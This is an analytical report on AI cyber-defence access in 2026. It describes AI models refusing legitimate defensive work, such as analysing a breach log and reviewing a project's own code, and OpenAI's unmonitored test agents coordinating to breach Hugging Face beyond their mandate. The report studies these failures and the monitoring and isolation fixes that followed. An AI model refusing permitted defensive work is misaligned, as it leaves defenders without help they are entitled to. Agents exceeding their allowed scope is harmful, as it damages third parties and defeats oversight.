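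The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai had released it only in mid-June. Analysis agents built on GLM-5.2 went through the whole log, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. A more permissive commercial service would not have done so, because the responders would still have had to send the log to outside computers.

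### Which services refused

Hugging Face did not name a provider at first. On 27 July, it published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Citing that account, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the team had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the same two models. "A large part" is milder than the original disclosure, in which Hugging Face wrote that the attempt "did not work", and it leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's models completed some of the analysis.

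The disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, but Forlini identifies only Anthropic, so the episode does not show how OpenAI's public models would have treated the same log. OpenAI's models do refuse other defensive work. The letter that opens *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to review the security of an open-source project for a member of the team behind it. One stopped early, and the other proposed handing the job to a less capable model. However, searching one's own code for flaws is a different task from analysing a log, and an attacker could make the same request about any public code.

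### Whether verified access was available

Two programmes already offered selected defenders more access than the public had. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, through which the companies controlled access to their most capable models for security work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access only after the breach. Joining earlier would not have loosened the limits on Anthropic's models, which were the ones that refused.

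It is unclear whether Anthropic had offered the responders anything similar or whether they had asked, which limits what the case can prove. If Hugging Face had applied and Anthropic had refused or left it waiting, the fault would lie in how Anthropic ran its access scheme. If nobody at Hugging Face had thought to apply, registering before an emergency might be enough to fix the problem.

Verified access had not reached Hugging Face, an obvious candidate. The company is well known in the AI industry, has its own security staff and hosts models for the public, so a provider would have had little trouble confirming its identity. A small company with the same problem would be harder to verify and less likely to know that such programmes exist.

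### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. Its comparison of hours with days is between AI analysis and the usual method, so it does not measure the delay the refusals caused.

On Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had reconstructed the timeline. The refused requests, the change of model and the analysis must therefore have taken at most about four days in total. The refusals probably accounted for a small part of that time, because Hugging Face had suitable hardware and staff who work with open-weight models every day.

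The refusals also seem to have come too late to affect the worst of the damage. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places GLM-5.2's work after the security team had contained the intrusion. METR found that the attack wound down anyway after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that the investigators could not determine. The responders did not face an intruder who adapted to each of their moves for weeks.

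Delay can still do harm after containment, because a stolen credential works until someone cancels it. Responders can't be sure they have cancelled every stolen credential until they know which ones the intruder took. Hugging Face reduced this risk by beginning to replace more credentials than the evidence required. That is a sensible precaution, but it takes work and disrupts services that rely on the old credentials.

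The refusals seem to have done Hugging Face little harm. The concern is mostly about other victims. A hospital with no spare hardware and no engineer who had ever run an open-weight model could not have switched to one within hours, and would have had to analyse the log by hand or hire someone to do it. If the attacker were still active, that delay could let them use a stolen key before the hospital cancelled it. This extrapolates from one well-equipped company, and nobody has measured how often refusals cause such delays.

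### What failed inside OpenAI

The breach was a failure to control behaviour. OpenAI had good reason to loosen refusals for the test, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack software if it refuses to try. But the company also left the agents unmonitored, for which it had no comparable reason. It already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

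The monitor available in early July might have done worse than that estimate suggests, because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make it better at catching this type of behaviour. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. That result comes from OpenAI's own test, designed after the event. The public set-up might also lower a model's score, which would defeat the purpose of measuring its full ability. A monitor that only watches would not lower the score.

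People also missed warnings. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, and evaluations resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The case closely fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' distinction between technical and institutional control. OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, but the people with the authority to do so lacked information that their colleagues had.

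OpenAI is the only source for most of this account. It limited METR and Redwood to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the company's own response. Three investigators spent six days on its premises. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, although they state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of AI models for their experiments, worth roughly $400,000. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts of agents and messages are good evidence of the scale of the attack, but they can't be used to check OpenAI's account of why it noticed so late.

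### Tighter and looser rules from one incident

The failure at OpenAI and the refusals at Hugging Face concern different kinds of control, so the same incident can support stricter rules for one and looser rules for the other. The table compares four possible rules with the events of July.

| Rule | Would it have prevented the breach? | Would it have helped the responders? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter refusals for everyone who uses public models | No, because OpenAI ran the agents internally without those safeguards | No, it would have blocked more of their work |
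| Mandatory monitoring and isolation of internal tests | Probably | Only by sparing them the attack |
| Fewer refusals for verified responders | No | Yes, if they had registered with the right provider beforehand |
| A ban on publishing the weights of models like GLM-5.2 | No | No, it would have removed the model they used |

The breach is a poor argument for a rule requiring stricter refusals in public chatbots, because such a rule could not have stopped it and would have made the response harder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals, recommends isolating whatever runs untrusted code and not assuming that the tools for responding to an attack will accept real attack material.

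A verified defender wants a capable agent that seldom refuses, much like the one OpenAI's testers had, and may want to run it on a live network full of real credentials. Wider access for defenders would put more such agents into use, which makes controlling their behaviour more important. A provider can reduce refusals without reducing supervision, by letting a responder's agent read attack code while limiting which systems it may touch and monitoring what it does.

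The breach is also weaker evidence than it first appeared that safeguards burden only honest users. In its disclosure, Hugging Face complained that safeguards stopped the defenders while no usage policy bound the attacker. It supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong. The attacking models had few restrictions because their own developer had removed them for a test. The defenders did face restrictions that the attacker did not, but this does not show how easily criminals get past the safeguards on public models.

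### The call for defender access

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, used the incident to call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI quoted him in its statement of 21 July, in which it also urged other defenders to apply for its Trusted Access programme. Both companies have a commercial interest in broader access, but in different forms. Hugging Face would profit from open models that anyone can download, because its platform depends on people sharing and using them, while OpenAI would profit from models that customers reach through its service.

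These interests don't make the complaint false. Hugging Face reported the refusals before anyone knew OpenAI was involved, and its account is consistent with the high refusal rates that Saebo and colleagues measured for legitimate security work. Hugging Face's first recommendation was narrower than Delangue's. It advised defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

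The advice is good for organisations that can afford it, but a self-run model is useful only while its abilities are close enough to the attacker's, which depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse a log after the event, but repairing a newly found flaw during an attack may require more capability. Hugging Face has not claimed that GLM-5.2 matched what Fable could have done without the refusals. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, including attackers.

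### The case for tighter containment

Others consider the refusals less important than the attack itself, in which hundreds of agents worked together for days against a company that none of them had been told to target. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last one. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

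OpenAI also called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", and wrote that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That may well be true, and it is a reason for other developers to check their own test environments. But this framing makes the failure sound more general than it was, because the lack of monitoring and the warnings that never reached the right people were OpenAI's own failures. Another company with similar models could have avoided both.

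The containment reading is the more plausible explanation of the cause, because Hugging Face would have had nothing to investigate if OpenAI had kept its agents inside the test. But it is less useful to the next victim, who may be attacked by a criminal using a model that no developer is monitoring. That victim will need help with its logs even if OpenAI fixes its test environments.

### What the developers have changed

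OpenAI has tightened its internal controls. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also built stronger isolation for risky work and paused some of its training. In July it acknowledged that the tighter controls slowed its own research.

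Less has changed for incident responders. The clearest change is that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access and promised to help Hugging Face's team use OpenAI's models to strengthen its defences. That will help one organisation with its next incident. The measures in OpenAI's August account cover isolation, monitoring, alignment and OpenAI's own handling of alerts. They do not include a faster way for a victim to get a model's help during an attack.

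Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released later in July, has looser safeguards that should interrupt fewer defenders, but no evidence links the change to the breach. The change also may not help with a log full of live attack code, the kind of material most likely to trigger a filter. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the service passes exchanges it flags as cybersecurity risks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which also has strict filters.

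## Project Glasswing and access for a few defenders

The models that refused requests from Hugging Face's responders were ones that anyone could pay to use. Three months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more tightly. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to offer it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic gave up wide access to keep both control and high capability, and relied on those organisations to protect everyone else in time.

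### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the model is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

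Mythos Preview's lead was largest in exploitation. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment. Mozilla had already repaired these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the test measured skill at building attacks rather than finding flaws.

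The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

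Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. Organisations with weak defences therefore had the most to fear from the model, but few of them were likely to be among the first 50 participants.

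OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model, was not far behind Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, then found that both models had substantially exceeded that trend.

### The terms of the head start

Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Its eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source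 security organisations.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, eight to fourteen months after the launch.

The choice of partners makes sense because many people run the same software. A repair to Windows or Linux protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reasoning does not apply to software that only one organisation uses, such as a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself, because no partner has a reason to look for mistakes in it.

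The funding was less well matched to the task, because Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations. Credits pay for computing, which helps most with finding flaws and can also help with drafting repairs, but they don't pay volunteers to check and release those repairs.

### From a discovered flaw to a protected user

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, told the maintainer, repaired the code and got users to install the new version. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of most of these stages for open-source software. It covers flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The figures for 2 November were:

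| Stage | Flaws | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 37,966 | Nobody has checked most of them |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | About one in six of those found |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Includes known flaws and some that maintainers will probably not fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic sent 3,225 of these directly, without the outside check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
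| Repaired by maintainers | 629 | About one in eight of those reported |
| Repair installed by users | No count | Anthropic warns that release does not guarantee wide installation |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and it does limit reporting. Many confirmed flaws remain unreported because Anthropic and the outside firms that review flaws lack the capacity to report them. But repair is slower than review. The firms reviewed 6,376 flaws, while maintainers repaired 629. Repairs also lag behind reports, so review is not the only obstacle.

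Maintainers have fallen further behind since the spring. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs. Over the next 164 days, reports rose by about 21 a day and repairs by about three. The backlog of reported but unrepaired flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

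In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily have before the details become public, some repairs had probably gone uncounted, and the people who fix software were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because by November maintainers had had those reports for more than 160 days. Even if all 629 repairs had been for those flaws, about 970 would remain unrepaired. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has since removed duplicate reports from its totals, which makes the comparison inexact, but duplicates and uncounted repairs would have to be very numerous to account for the 970.

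Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. This average can include only flaws already repaired, so it gives little idea of how long the others will take.

Open-source maintainers were overloaded from the start. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A joint report by three security groups, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers used AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

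If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, as they seem to have done in May, the number of repairs understates the protection. They had repaired 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), compared with 6% of all reported flaws, but most of the serious flaws remained open.

### Faster repair where the finder owns the code

Repairs came much faster when the people who found a flaw could also change the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans its customers' code, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. The product then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that anyone could pay to use.

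Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. The 2,100 repairs may include many minor ones, so the totals aren't comparable measures of protection. But they suggest that having staff with the authority to change the code can matter more for timely repair than having the strongest model.

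Glasswing's large partners should have benefited most, since they had both the strongest model and control of their own software. In the first month they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. In its May update, Anthropic did not report how many of these they had repaired. It gave only signs of activity, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. The best public figures therefore cover open-source projects, where repair is hardest, and they probably make the programme as a whole look slower than it was.

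Installing the repairs could take even longer. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for around 45 days after a repair is released, so that users have time to update. Once the details are public, a machine without the update may be more at risk than before the flaw was found.

### Checking Anthropic's count

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, and outsiders have had trouble confirming them. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, complained in his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it on the details. Keeping the details of an unrepaired flaw secret is normal, because publishing them would help attackers. He was right about the repairs, and the share repaired has since doubled to only about 12%.

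Anthropic offers a partial check by publishing a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can compare them with the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has changed them. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone fixed it.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the headline figures nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed 421 repairs at the time, but he could find only 202 in the ledger. Anthropic had updated the ledger in just two large batches, so the mismatch may reflect poor record-keeping more than exaggeration. Even so, the ledger is of limited use for checking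 the claim because it contains less than half of the repairs.

His comparison of severity ratings matters more in practice. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. A volunteer who relies on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first will spend time on many flaws that could have waited.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers could too, which is a reason to report flaws quickly. Some maintainers had asked for slower reporting, but they can't decide how urgent a flaw is until they know about it. Helping overloaded maintainers with repairs is probably better than delaying the reports.

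### Who had to wait

The first group of participants contained few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from those sectors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access. Apart from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had the model for testing, foreign governments appear to have waited about two months for access, and many may have waited longer.

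Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme then included roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) presented the Linux Foundation's part in the programme as a way to give open-source maintainers advanced AI, and maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic scheme. But Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, and many of their maintainers probably received the model's findings without being able to use it. With direct access, they could choose what to examine and ask for help writing the repair, which would be more useful than a longer list of faults.

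Small firms had to rely on public models for longer. Anthropic next released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos-class model with dual-use cyber work blocked. (The US government suspended access to it for a time in June.) Anthropic had written that month that no safeguards were yet both strong and precise enough for a general release. Blocking all dual-use cyber work avoided the need for precision but also withheld the abilities that defenders wanted.

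On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code through Claude Security. They would receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but would not have direct access to the model, and could not ask it to build an attack. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products on similar terms, and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

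Like the recast answers, this arrangement helps defenders while giving less to attackers. A dishonest customer can still learn where a flaw is from the suggested repair. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, and the more reliably it can enforce that rule, the less an attacker can learn about other people's software.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme that includes its latest Mythos model and has three levels of access. Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access level. Ordinary security teams had waited six months before they could apply for direct use. OpenAI had chosen to admit many more defenders to its own programme.

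Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people outside the programme had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day it was announced, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating.

### Whether small models could do the same work

If models that anyone can download could do what Mythos Preview did, the restriction would have burdened defenders without keeping much from attackers. The most widely cited evidence that they could comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

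All eight models that Fort tested detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens. But Fort had shown them the single function that contained the flaw and explained that its data came from the network. Finding a faulty function among millions of lines of code is a much larger task, and Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on how well the models would perform in an autonomous search.

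The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight fully explained it, even though the prompt included a hint about the type of mistake. Fort also gave six models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one called the code safe in all three runs. A model that reports a vulnerability in any code will catch every real flaw, so the perfect score on the original function is weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

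Fort's *System Over Model* answers the main objection with a second experiment. It describes a simple program that gives every file in a codebase to a cheap model, along with general advice on common kinds of flaw, and then has the model check its own findings. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs when given the whole file and no hint about that flaw. They reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18 runs, although this doesn't count false alarms about other parts of the file.

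Fort then ran the program on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of findings passed its automatic checks. After closer review of the 30 to 40 most promising, AISLE reported several real bugs, and a maintainer confirmed at least one. The computing, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total. This is good evidence that cheap models can make new discoveries if specialists build the right software around them. Fort didn't report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw this way, and he noted that the method would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE had previously found.

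Another security company, Semgrep, used a simpler set-up and got a very different result. Its *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which researchers gave five public models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the relevant file and asked them to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a former penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission), none of the models correctly identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and most attempts still failed when the researchers pointed to the right function.

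The two companies' results are compatible because AISLE's software supplied expertise that Semgrep's plain request did not. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program and let it experiment. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities may therefore be that it needs less expert help. That would matter to an unskilled attacker, but perhaps not for long, because AISLE has published its software for anyone to use.

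### The stronger case for restricting exploitation

The evidence for a large lead is better for building attacks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* cites ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. The essay concludes that the two models have similar general hacking skills and GPT-5.5 is better value for most work, but Mythos Preview is probably much better at discovering and exploiting new flaws. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes exploitation as the model's biggest advance.

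Fort asked small models to reason about an attack but did not test whether they could build a working one. None came up with the inventive step that Mythos Preview had used against FreeBSD. He accepts that this ability may require a frontier model but argues that defenders rarely need it.

That argument weakens his case against the restriction. If cheap models can find flaws and defenders rarely need to exploit them, then the excluded defenders lost little when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and attackers were denied a dangerous ability. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* has the same problem. It argues that the abilities Anthropic wanted to restrict were already public, so defenders should prepare for that. If it is right about discovery, defenders could have begun preparing without Mythos.

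But exploitation also has defensive value. A working attack proves that a flaw is real, as Semgrep points out, so a model that can build one could spare reviewers many false alarms. Cheap models that produce hundreds of doubtful findings add to the queue for human review, already one of the slowest parts of the process. Exclusion may therefore have hurt defenders' ability to sort through findings more than their ability to discover flaws.

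Results from real projects don't settle how large the loss was. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said other AI tools had already found a dozen or more, and called Mythos a marketing stunt. But cURL is unusually well checked, and the earlier tools may have already found the easier flaws. The 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox suggest Mythos was more useful on a larger and more complicated program, though that total also depends on how much effort went into searching.

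Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. AISLE competes with Anthropic's security tools, and according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Schneier advises AISLE. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that its model is too powerful to release. Independent tests by the AI Security Institute support the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance over Opus 4.6. They provide less evidence of its lead over other developers' models, and they can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

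On this evidence, a temporary limit on exploitation was reasonable in April. The case for denying defenders search and repair was much weaker, and Anthropic's August arrangement shows that it could at least partly separate those uses from exploitation. If Anthropic had offered that arrangement at launch, small firms might have had search and repair four months earlier without receiving a tool for building attacks. Anthropic says it was still developing the necessary safeguards during those months, so an earlier offer may not have been safe.

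### Who chooses the defenders

Fort also objects that restricted access puts an important defensive ability "behind a single API", meaning a service that one company controls. He argues that software security should not depend on a single company or coalition. This objection partly conflicts with his finding that cheap models can do much of the work. It is stronger where Mythos Preview was better, because Anthropic was deciding which organisations could use abilities that nobody else offered.

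Those decisions have commercial effects. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and early use of a stronger model could help them win customers from smaller rivals that had no access. The August plan to put Mythos 5 inside partners' products would let many more people benefit from it, but could also make them more dependent on the partners.

Giving only a few defenders access can still benefit many others, because a flaw repaired in Linux is repaired for everyone. But Anthropic and the six security firms that check its findings also hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which a thief or an intelligence agency could use for attacks. Slow repair increases this risk by letting the collection grow.

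Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work. Such a body could choose participants by the number of people they protect and judge which maintainers most need paid help. It would still have to exclude some applicants, but a company whose rivals had early access could appeal to someone other than the seller of the model. Under the October scheme, security teams still apply to Anthropic.

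## OpenAI's verified access for cyber defenders

A week after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI said it would open its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI saw similar risks but wanted to spread its tools widely among defenders while keeping attackers out. It verifies users' identities, then gives trusted users models that refuse fewer requests.

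### Matching capabilities to defenders

Both programmes are forms of differential access, which shapes who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The mildest form is to promote access, where the developer releases a model openly and helps defenders adopt it. A developer that manages access reserves some functions for users it has checked, usually in tiers. Under the strictest form, deny by default, the developer admits only a few defenders or, at the extreme, only its own staff and governments. It can still help other defenders, for example by testing their systems.

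The choice depends first on what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute grades cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). A cautious developer scores each kind of work separately and uses the highest score, so a model that rates 2 for reading logs and 5 for building attacks counts as a 5. This rule is easy to apply, but it can deny log analysis to people who need only that, unless the developer can separate the two skills.

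The choice also depends on the defender's maturity and importance. Maturity is the ability to use a powerful model well and keep it secure. Importance is the harm that would follow if the defender failed, including harm to others who rely on its work. The maker of a major operating system ranks high on both, so it is an early candidate for nearly unrestricted access. A small shop ranks low on both and gets the public model.

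A regional hospital with two IT staff and no security specialist is harder to place in the queue for access. It is important enough to go near the front, because an attack could stop surgery, but its staff share passwords and can't tell a real finding from a false alarm, so its lack of security maturity puts it near the back. Without access, the hospital has only a public chatbot, but if the developer gives it a model that builds working attacks, an intruder who steals a password gets that model too. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the hospital will need more protection while the developer will demand more security maturity.

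The developer has better options than these. It can offer the hospital a narrower tool that reads logs and checks settings but can't build attacks. It can give the full model to a security company that works for the hospital, so that the hospital receives findings and repairs without holding an account. It can also pay for training until the hospital can manage an account itself. The security company is probably the best choice for a hospital that needs help this year, although the hospital will have to wait if the same attack hits forty of the company's clients in one week.

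### How a defender gets access

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals apply for access by verifying their identity online, while companies request it through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reported that individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.

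Approved users get existing models with safeguards that interrupt dual-use work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research as examples. Users who want more access have to ask for a higher tier and provide further evidence that they are defenders. In April, the highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, a use that Anthropic still blocked on its public models in July. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

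In exchange, users accept more scrutiny. OpenAI may limit access to its permissive models for customers with zero data retention, which means it keeps no record of their requests or the models' answers. It is especially cautious about customers who use the models through another company's platform, where it can see less of what they do.

In November, OpenAI added further checks for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest cyber model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring specific to cyber tasks, checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, requests from a customer's software must also come from an approved network.

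OpenAI hosts these models, so it can cut off a user's access. But its April and September announcements don't explain what would lead it to do so, how much warning the user would get or whether they could appeal. If monitoring wrongly flagged a security team in the middle of an incident, losing access could be as harmful as the refusals that the programme exists to prevent.

### The Blue and Red tiers

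In June, OpenAI grouped Trusted Access and several security products under the name Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI divided access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking fixes. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including building exploits for authorised tests.

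OpenAI measured how often its models carried out a set of defenders' requests. TechRadar could not verify the results:

| Access | Model | Requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |
| Previous cyber model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |

On this test, Blue carried out only one more request in every 200 than ordinary access did. TechRadar describes the requests as typical of defenders analysing code or looking for vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with Saebo and colleagues' finding that the related model GPT-5.6 Terra rarely refused even requests for proofs of concept. OpenAI's test probably consisted mostly of riskier requests, since the company built GPT-5.6-Cyber after researchers complained of persistent refusals by its predecessor.

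Blue may therefore help much more with routine work than the figures suggest, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with it. But a defender who must prove that a flaw is exploitable will probably need Red. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

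### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. It classified GPT-5.4 as High.

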